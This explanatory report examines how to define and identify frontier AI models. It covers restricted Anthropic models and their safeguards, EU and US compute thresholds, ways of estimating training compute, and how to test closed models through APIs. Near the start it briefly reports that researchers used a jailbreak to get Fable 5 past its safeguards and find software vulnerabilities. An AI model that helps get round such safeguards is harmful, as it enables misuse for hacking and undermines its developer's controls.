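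From April until 9 June, partners had Mythos Preview and the public had no version of it, so the best model known to exist and the best public model had different weights. Since July, the known gap at Anthropic has come mostly from safeguards, which Anthropic can change without training anything. To get Fable 5 back online, it added a classifier that blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and it later relaxed the biology safeguards. Both changes altered what the public could do with the same weights.

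The public also gets some of Mythos's abilities indirectly. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a product powered by Mythos 5.1 that scans the customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. These customers can't ask the restricted model whatever they like.

The distinction between Fable and Mythos matters little for theft, because a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's and could run them without the classifiers. For misuse through the API, the distinction depends on how well the safeguards work. The June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and had used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic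 said the jailbreak had not given anyone abilities specific to Mythos. A more powerful jailbreak would give users those abilities, and the best public model for hacking would then effectively be Mythos.

### Whether the best models will stay inside

Fable and Mythos show how a company can release a model and still limit its most sensitive uses. Many AI researchers have expected companies to withhold more than that. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. One question was whether companies would publicly release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release,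 and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company.

Field and colleagues also report a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. This wording is broader, so it probably includes some people with mixed views, since someone could expect more secrecy and still expect many good models to reach the public.

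The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to help its competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of computing power, since serving customers leaves a company with less for its own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason against secrecy. A startup founder argued that secrecy is less likely than people think, because holding a model back is expensive and the laboratories must keep raising money.

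The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample was not random. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the Mythos models existed, but some participants anticipated something like Fable, suggesting that companies might sell restricted or weaker versions and keep the full abilities for themselves. Fable 5 fits neither of the simple predictions, because Anthropic put the underlying model on sale but tried to block its use for building rival models.

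If the participants who expected secrecy are right, the best public model will become a worse guide to what companies can do in their own research, though it will still show well what everyone else can buy.

### Naming the comparison set

Anyone making a claim about the frontier should specify which models they are comparing, since no comparison set suits every purpose. "Best public model" suits a buyer, and "best open-weight model" suits research that has to be repeatable. "Best model known to exist" also includes partner-only and internal models that their developers have disclosed. An unqualified "best model" covers secret models too, so no outsider can support it.

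In early December 2026, Fable 5.2 was the best public model, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and Mythos 5.2 was arguably the best model known to exist. Where safeguards affect the result, a claim that a model leads should also specify the configuration and subject area. For example, "Claude leads in cybersecurity" could refer to Mythos, which few people can use, or to Fable, which may route the question to an older model.

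## Applying legal thresholds when training compute is secret

Legislators have mostly set fixed thresholds rather than naming a set of models to compare against. In American state laws, and in the first test in European law, the threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers can apply this test to their own models because they know how much computing they used, but outsiders usually have to estimate the figure for a closed model.

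### The thresholds and their dates

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. As LawAI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order described the models it targeted in terms of risk, then added a placeholder that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The placeholder covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since written the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold into law.

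California was the first state to set a threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same wording. New York's law originally also set a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered models distilled from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

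| Law | Test for a model | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the developer can rebut | Rules for general-purpose models in effect since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
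| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

In all three states, any developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it deploys the model, and must report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no state had required before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

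The EU AI Act doesn't use the word "frontier". Its nearest category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", set out in *Article 51* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. A model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

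This presumption substitutes for a comparison with other models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the definition in Article 3(64), which covers capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The word "recorded" could matter for secret models. On a plain reading, an ability that nobody has measured can't raise the standard, so the European test would work much like the Frontier Model Forum's rule. But a company's private test results are also a record, and the definition doesn't specify whose records count.

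Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also add models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may still pose systemic risk, for example because of its reach or the software around it.

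Under the European rules, a model above the compute threshold is therefore probably in the category, but one below it could be too. In the three states, the threshold determines whether a model qualifies, and the statutes don't let officials add a particular model that falls below it.

### What publishing the weights changes

None of these tests asks whether the weights are secret, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's legal classification did not change when Moonshot published its weights.

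The state laws also treat selling API access and publishing weights alike. Both count as "deploying" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying a model to selected partners appears to count too, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Claude Mythos 5.2 took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, California would require a transparency report from Anthropic even though the public can't use the model.

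A small firm that downloads a very large model with published weights and fine-tunes it using little computing doesn't seem to become a frontier developer under California or New York law. Both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some technical documentation requirements. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a genuinely open licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use.

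Meta's Muse Wonder shows how much this exemption matters. Meta released the model on 12 October 2026 through its API and its own products, and claimed that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta published no benchmarks and did not say whether it would release the weights. Constantin (2026) argued in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations under the Act would depend on whether it released them.

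That is true only if Muse Wonder is outside the systemic-risk category, because the exemption in Article 53 does not cover models in that category. Meta's most capable model in late 2026 very probably took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. If so, publishing the weights would not excuse Meta from the documentation unless Meta also persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. The exemption is more useful for smaller models, such as the distilled 30-billion-weight model Meta has already released openly.

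### Models used only in-house

An internal-only model can be a frontier model under all three state laws, because the definition depends only on training. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. If SB 53 had been in force in the summer of 2025 and OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model could have legally been a frontier model for months without any public notice.

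Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. An earlier version of the California bill would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to a state Assembly analysis.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU, California, New York and a proposed federal law treat internal use, and finds that it is often unclear when the rules apply. For example, the California and New York laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on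 the results.

Another gap arises because a company can change an in-house model every day, with no customers to demand a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable. But if the company judged each change minor, its own criteria may never have required a new disclosure, and the next quarterly report would give the state only a summary.

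The third gap is that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. The federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know that the developer had trained a model large enough to be covered. The bill would also forbid companies to deploy models that don't comply, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could break the rules for years without regulators finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

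European law is harder to interpret on this point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Kwon and Casper nevertheless argue that the Act covers most models that companies use internally. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Supplying a system for one's "own use" counts as putting it into service. A company that connects a model to its own code and lets its staff use it may therefore have put the model on the market without selling it to anyone.

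Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries here remain untested. They think the exception for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development.

They also expect European regulators to learn little about internal models, even if the Act covers them. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer must provide a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer should have to provide the detailed report too, and a regulator who accepted their reading would have grounds to ask for it.

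### Who has to report compute

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the test for high impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The notice must include information showing that the model qualifies, so a developer that crosses the compute threshold has to document its compute. It can often do so before training ends because companies allocate computing resources in advance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

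The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. An outsider who finds a closed model on that list knows its legal status. The Act doesn't require the list to include compute figures, so the outsider may not know how far the model is above the compute threshold, or whether the Commission added it for some other reason.

The American laws don't require companies to publish their models' training compute or routinely report it to the state. California's transparency reports must include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to include its training compute. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, giving the company's names, addresses, main owners and, in New York, contact people. New York's regulator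 can ask for more information.

New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. From 2027, a company's presence on that list will be good evidence that it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The list won't identify the model. A company with ten models on sale might have only one above the threshold, and that one might be used only inside the company.

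Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent check. From 2028, a large developer must give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. An auditor could plausibly ask for training records to confirm which models the law covers. But the audit's stated purpose is to check whether the company complies with its duties, and the published version may be redacted, so the public could learn that a company passed without learning how much compute any model used.

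### Estimating compute from outside

One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

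Suppose a company trains a closed model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and utilisation is 35%. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The model is a frontier model in all three states. With 30,000 chips and everything else the same, the total is about 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the American threshold but more than eight times the European one.

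Outsiders seldom know any of these inputs exactly, so the table below varies the number of chips by 20% either way, utilisation from 25% to 45%, and training time from 60 to 120 days.

| Hypothetical run | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 chips | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| About 30,000 chips | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

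Even the lowest estimate for the larger run is just above the American threshold, so the outsider can call the model a frontier model with reasonable confidence. The smaller run could be on either side, since raising its utilisation from 35% to 43% would put it over. Every estimate for both runs is well above the European threshold.

The hardware method depends on knowing how much of its equipment a company used to train the model. A company that announces a data centre with 100,000 chips may use some of them to serve customers, run experiments or train other models. Multiplying the data centre's full computing capacity by the time since the last release gives an upper limit on training compute, which can be several times the actual figure.

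The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of six. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula should include only those weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion for each token, so using the full number would overstate its compute by a factor of about 27.

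With 104 billion weights in use, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 6.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per training token. It would pass the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and the American one after about 160 trillion. Anyone can count an open model's weights from its files, but the number of training tokens has to come from the developer. The developer of a closed model may keep both numbers secret.

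Both methods can miss work that the laws count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates that 10% to 20% of a model's training compute now goes into post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. If the run on 30,000 chips covers only the main training and post-training takes 10% of the total, the total is 9.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, still under the American threshold. At 20%, it rises to 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model is legally a frontier model.

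Even the developer may not be sure which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, or computing lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They warn that states with the same threshold may answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another.

Outsiders have no usable training compute figure for most recent closed models. Epoch AI has no estimate for 24 of 26 closed models released from August 2025 to April 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It marks its estimates for the other two, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as speculative. Epoch has estimates it marks as likely for several open-weight models from late 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, but it has no estimate for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5, which are also open-weight.

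The estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it is speculative. The true figure could easily be just over 50% higher, which would make GPT-5 a frontier model under the American definition. GPT-5 is much more clearly above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because the estimate would have to be more than six times too high for the true figure to fall below it.

### How well compute predicts capability

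Models with similar abilities can fall on different sides of these thresholds. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and its capability index, the ECI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
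| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | No | No |

GPT-5, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, score within three points of one another, and their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Yet if the estimates are right, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 86 times as much. GPT-4 is above the European threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher.

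The comparison is limited because both of the largest figures are speculative and Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after the other two recent models, which gave its developer time to benefit from better training methods. More compute may still have made Grok 4 better than it would otherwise have been. But a court or regulator has to classify models that different companies trained at different times, and compute is a rough guide for that purpose. When Kimi K2.5 appeared, it beat the Frontier Model Forum's one-year bar by more than five points but fell short of both legal thresholds. The Commission could still bring it into the European category because of its capabilities, but the American states could not do the same.

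Crossing a legal compute threshold is weak evidence that a closed model is among the best. A training compute estimate above 10<sup>26</sup> operations shows that the developer made a very large investment. An estimate below that is even weaker evidence that the model is not among the best, because a company with efficient methods may have matched its rivals with a fraction of their compute.

### Fixed thresholds and the case for changing them

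The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can know before training whether a model will cross it, and can prepare its security and safety tests in time. A number also leaves less room for dispute than a phrase such as "highly capable".

LawAI's paper describes compute as easy to monitor and verify, which is true for an inspector with access to the company's records but much less so for a researcher or journalist who has to guess the size of a training run.

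A fixed threshold will eventually cover too many models. According to Rijo, Epoch AI counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by June 2025. The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Maldonado cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 such models by 2027. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives projections for 2030 of 239 models above 10<sup>26</sup> and 357 above 10<sup>25</sup>. Most of those would be far behind the best models of their time, so the legal term "frontier model" would come to mean little more than "large model".

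The same threshold can also miss capable models. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, and distillation lets them transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improve when they get more computing time for each question, and that computing isn't part of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

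Raising the compute threshold would exclude mediocre models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. California faced this tradeoff with SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its May 2024 version also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024, which would have covered efficient new models. The final version dropped that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded large models once computing became cheap.

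The EU can adjust its rules more easily than California can. The Commission can amend its threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes, and it can designate individual models. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations count against a definition based on capability.

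Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, develop a definition of frontier models based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would probably classify public models better than a compute threshold does. For internal models, it would depend on tests that the company ran or allowed others to run. The European approach looks sounder. It uses compute as an early trigger and lets regulators add models that turn out to be more capable than their compute suggests.

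### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies, rather than models, once their annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passes a set amount. The rules could then cover a company's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret training methods and guards against sabotage by its own staff. They note that American law has long regulated financial and insurance companies this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

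A threshold based on total spending would avoid many of the problems of counting compute, because the size of a single training run would matter much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry, for instance, that a large model could help its developer discover a much more efficient design. A new model with that design might fall below a compute threshold even though it would not exist without the larger one. They also expect companies to keep models just under any compute threshold, and regulators to respond with costly investigations of training practices.

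The proposal also deals better with secret models. A company's spending would trigger its duties even if the regulator did not know that an internal model existed. A regulator could also check total spending against the company's accounts more easily than it could check the compute used in one training run, although companies could still dispute what counts as AI research.

The state laws already rely partly on company size, reserving their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so applying it still depends on knowing the training compute. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can build. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products could train a leading model and avoid the heavier duties, though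 a test based on spending would include it.

The main weakness of a company test is that it would miss a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this for now because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American firms build them. But California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

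If the legal test applied to companies instead of models, officials could impose duties on a developer without deciding whether any particular model was at the frontier. Buyers and researchers who want to know whether a closed model is at the frontier would still have to find out what it can do.

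## Testing a closed model through its API

Anyone who can pay for API access can learn a good deal about a closed model by giving it tasks and grading the answers. But the tester can't inspect the model behind the API or prevent it from being changed. A careful tester records the model version, chooses tasks that are unlikely to be in its training data, and fixes the software and budget before seeing any results. The tester then runs each task several times, reports a margin of error, and repeats the test some months later.

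### Recording which model answered

A product name is seldom precise enough to identify the model tested. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. On the newest test, Argon scores 97.46% and Carbon 99.09%. A tester should record the full version name, the date, the company serving the model and every setting used. Some APIs offer both a dated version and a general name that always points to the newest one. The dated version is better for testing because the general name may point to a different model next month.

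GPT-4's programming answers also changed between March and June 2023, as its answers about prime numbers did. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting, because the June version put extra marks around its code and the test ran those marks as part of the code. A score can collapse even when the model is no worse at the task, so reading some of the answers after a sudden drop is useful.

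The version of a model on a leaderboard can also differ from the version the developer offers. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta had released ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. Because Meta had published that version's weights, outsiders could be sure which model the lower ranking described. With a closed model, they have to trust the developer that the API and the leaderboard use the same version.

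Statistics can help where the developer's word is all there is. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to tell whether two services are running the same model. The tester sends both the same prompts, collects several answers to each, and counts the positions at which two answers to one prompt have the same character. The measure is

distance = average match within the first service's answers + average match within the second's − 2 × average match between the two

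If both services run the same model, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose answers from the first service match one another in 20 positions on average, answers from the second in 26, and answers across the two in 19. The distance is 20 + 26 − (2 × 19) = 8. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the distance each time. If almost none of the random splits gives a distance as large as 8, the services very probably differ.

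In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's chance of catching an altered model, such as one whose weights the provider had stored less precisely to save money, was typically 77%. It almost always caught an unrelated model that had been substituted. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per check. The output of 11 services differed from that of the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 differed from Meta's own as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

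A closed model has no published weights for a tester to compare against. The tester can instead save a set of answers on the first day and compare later answers with it. This will reveal a change, but it can't show that the service was running the advertised model to begin with. It also doesn't identify the cause, which could be new weights, new hidden instructions or weights stored less precisely. Some of these changes may hardly affect the model's benchmark score. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sets of answers was only moderately linked to the difference in accuracy on programming tasks.

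A reseller is easier to check, because its customers can use the developer's official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed detectably from the official models' answers. A tester should therefore use the official API or check the reseller first. A reseller that passes may still not be serving the real model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

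### Choosing tasks the model has not seen

A model that was trained on a question may have memorized the answer, in which case its score overstates how well it can handle new questions. API testing increases this risk because it sends every question to machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but an outside tester can't check whether the developer complies. Keeping the answer key secret helps only a little, since the developer's staff or a stronger model could work out the answers.

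ARC Prize calls the questions it uses for commercial models "Semi-Private" for this reason. In its separate competition, the winning programs can run offline, so the organisers can test them on questions that never reach an AI company.

Leakage usually shows up as a higher score on old questions than on new ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of a public set from 2025 and 70% of a new set written in the same style. The model may have memorized the old questions, or the new ones may be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set appeared can help show which. If it also scores 20 points lower on the new set, difficulty is the more likely cause. If it does equally well on both, the newer model has probably seen the old questions.

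An organisation's own work is a good source of fresh tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index. The result is useful to an employer, but it doesn't count against calling either one a frontier model, because the comparative definitions depend only on how a model performs against other models.

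Private tasks are harder for others to check. A tester can reduce the problem by publishing the marking rules and a few sample tasks, then releasing the rest once a new set is ready.

### Fixing the harness and the budget

A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools and memory. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another. The test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person.

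ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses features the developer built for its own model to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
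| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable's second score, which comes from ARC Prize's list of results. That list has one score per model, and the other two models' scores match their adapter scores, so Fable's is very probably an adapter score too. In November, Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower standard score of 79% for Fable.

The perfect score is evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools for long tasks, which is useful to customers who build on OpenAI's API because they can use those tools. The standard scores are the right evidence for comparing models under the same minimal conditions. On those scores, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine or eleven points, depending on which figure for Fable is right.

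Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% or 79% supports neither claim, because GPT-6.2 Astra had help that Fable didn't get. If Fable's 97.7% is an adapter score, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points when each model has its own developer's tools. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the harness, and a report that declares a winner is incomplete unless it specifies the harness used.

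The same mistake can exaggerate progress between generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the previous Astra model, advertised 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published a score of 62.7% on the standard harness the same day. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on that harness, so the improvement was 55 points. That is very large, but well short of the 92 points the advertised score suggests.

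OpenAI objected to the standard harness in August, when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings and reported that the model outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

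OpenAI's objection is sound when a test is meant to measure what a model can do. A model trained to build on its earlier reasoning performs much worse when the harness discards that reasoning, and another model may be less affected. But if every developer supplies its own software, nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is the best solution. For deciding whether a model is at the frontier, the adapted score deserves more weight if rival models get the same kind of help.

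Testers also need to decide, before seeing any scores, whether to give each model the same amount of money or the same effort setting. Either rule is defensible, but the two may produce different rankings. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at $26,098 for the whole test, against $49,791 with reasoning switched off.

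### Why a score is a minimum

Safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Suppose a tester sends a closed model 100 cybersecurity tasks, and it solves 54, fails 6 and refuses 40. A customer can expect the service to solve 54% of such tasks. The underlying model might solve anywhere from 54 to 94 of the 100, depending on how it would have done on the 40 it refused. Its 90% success rate on the 60 tasks it attempted is a poor estimate of its overall ability, because the refused tasks may be harder.

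Refusals and answers from a substitute model each need their own column in the results. When Fable 5 passed a risky request to Opus 4.8, a tester who didn't notice would have attributed Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5. Silently weakened answers, such as Fable 5's first ones on frontier AI development, are a worse problem because a tester could easily mistake the weakening for a lack of skill.

Weak elicitation also makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance, for example by improving the prompt, letting the model run code, or letting it check its work. A sensible precaution is to spend a fixed amount of time improving the setup on practice tasks, then leave it unchanged for the real test. If the practice score is still rising when the time runs out, the final score probably understates the model's ability.

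A well-run API test can therefore show that a service did at least this well on these tasks on this date, but it can't set an upper limit on what the model can do. Someone who had run only the standard harness on GPT-6 Astra might have concluded that about a third of ARC-AGI-3 was beyond it, and running the adapted harness would have shown that this was wrong.

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. If a closed model solves fresh problems that only the leading models can solve, it belongs among them, however the tester built the harness. A failure is harder to interpret because the tester still has to rule out refusals, a poor prompt, a small budget and temporary problems with the service.

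An API test also doesn't show how the version used by the developer's staff performs. They may be using a newer snapshot, more computing power or a version without safeguards. Outside testers can normally use such a version only by arrangement with the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to Claude Mythos 5.2 this way before its release.

### Running several attempts and reporting uncertainty

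Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Running each task several times gives a less noisy result than running it once, but the tester must then choose what to report.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

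1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

Both figures are correct, but the 97% success rate over ten attempts matters mainly to somebody who can recognise a right answer automatically, such as a programmer with a thorough set of tests or an attacker who needs to break in only once. For a customer who will read one answer and act on it, the relevant figure is the 30% rate for a single attempt. Comparing one model's best of ten with another's single attempt would make a weak model look excellent.

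Repeating each task doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Running twenty tasks ten times each produces 200 results, but an unlucky choice of tasks will affect all of them.

For a score *p* on *n* tasks with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. If a second model solves 79 of a different 100 tasks, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the second model may be no better than the first.

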